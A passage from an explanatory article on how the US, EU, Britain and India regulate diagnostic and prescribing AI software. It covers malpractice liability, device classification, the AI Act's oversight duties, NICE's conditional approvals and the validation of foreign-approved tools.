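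Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding the software could be legally risky for doctors. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 56% when no AI was used. Fewer did so when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Doctors who fear such verdicts may accept doubtful advice, which would add to overreliance. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by recording the tool's error rates and letting doctors note briefly why they rejected an alert.

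The case for holding the maker responsible is stronger when no doctor reviews the decision. The company behind IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the software's performance. In Utah, every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, even in later phases when that doctor may never have read it. Companies must have malpractice cover or insure themselves, and the state says they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

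Yet Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, so a court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but an injured patient would have to bring a case to find out. The state could remove the doubt by banning such terms in its next agreement.

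### Europe's device classes and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could do. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

| Class | Decisions that the software informs | Who assesses the device |
|---|---|---|
| I | None about diagnosis or treatment | Usually the maker alone |
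| IIa | Diagnosis or treatment, with less serious consequences | Notified body |
| IIb | Those that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | Notified body |
| III | Those that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Notified body, with the strictest review |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. The text adviser in the earlier example, which helps doctors assess a dark spot, might not need FDA review but would need a notified body's certificate in Europe. The European approach fits the evidence better than the American distinction between text and images, because bad advice about a melanoma is dangerous in either form.

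Prof. Valmed received its European certificate in March 2025 as a "copilot" for doctors, MedPage Today reports. It is a class IIb device, so a notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines its technical file, which must cover risks, software testing and clinical evidence. The maker must also keep collecting safety data and report on them every year. The regulation doesn't generally require a new clinical trial for class IIb software, and a maker can rely partly on published studies. The certificate therefore didn't depend on showing that doctors diagnose better with the tool, and the later randomised trial found no such improvement.

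The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve each output, so it leaves room for autonomous systems. Hospitals must monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it.

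These duties were originally due to begin for medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct duties to avoid overlap with device law. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to businesses that build on their models. The FDA has so far only suggested a voluntary version of this disclosure.

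A new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured Europeans to sue. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. If a case is too technically complex for the patient to prove a defect, a court may presume one, which the maker can then try to rebut. A doctor's liability for following or ignoring the software will still depend on national malpractice law.

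### Britain's separate decision about use

Great Britain's rules come from older European directives, which let makers of much diagnostic software put it in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans stricter classes. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and the regulator work out how to test difficult products. Unlike Utah's pilots, the programme does not allow software to prescribe.

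The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reviews the evidence and advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether a legal product is worth using. In 2023 it found too little evidence to recommend AI that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays from general practice, although companies could already sell it. In 2025 NICE gave conditional support to DERM, which sorts skin lesions in people whose doctors suspect cancer and can identify harmless ones without a dermatologist. NHS services may use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence, including on how well it works on darker skin.

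This arrangement addresses a weakness of device approval, because the body that advises on spending can ask whether patients and the health service benefit. It also funds part of the evidence through ordinary use of the software. However, a service may come to depend on the software before the results arrive, which would make it harder to act on an unfavourable finding.

### India and the limits of foreign approval

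Many places in India have no doctor, but the country's rules wouldn't permit a service like Doctronic's. The government's 2020 telemedicine guidelines forbid AI platforms to counsel patients or prescribe medicines, though AI may assist a registered doctor. A health worker could use software to decide whom to refer, but the patient would still need a doctor for most prescriptions.

India relies partly on foreign regulators for medical devices. Its 2017 rules generally let an importer get a licence without a clinical investigation in India if the product is already approved and sold in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada or Australia. Relying on foreign approvals avoids the cost of repeating every trial in a small market, and can bring a useful device to patients years earlier.

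But foreign approval may not settle whether a product suits an Indian clinic. An American clearance may cover only certain patients or one camera. Accuracy can also change between countries. The tuberculosis software CAD4TB found only 64% of cases in South Africa at a threshold that had worked well elsewhere. Relying on American clearance also doesn't help with software that the FDA exempts. A text adviser for doctors might never receive a clearance, and a country that treated the exemption as approval would be accepting a product that no regulator had examined.

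A short local test can fill much of the gap. If a program detects 90 of 100 confirmed cases, its true sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%, which is precise enough to expose a failure as large as the South African one. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 100 cases would require screening about 5,000 people, but a hospital with stored X-rays and confirmed diagnoses could run the test without recruiting anyone. Neighbouring countries with similar patients and equipment could also share the cost.
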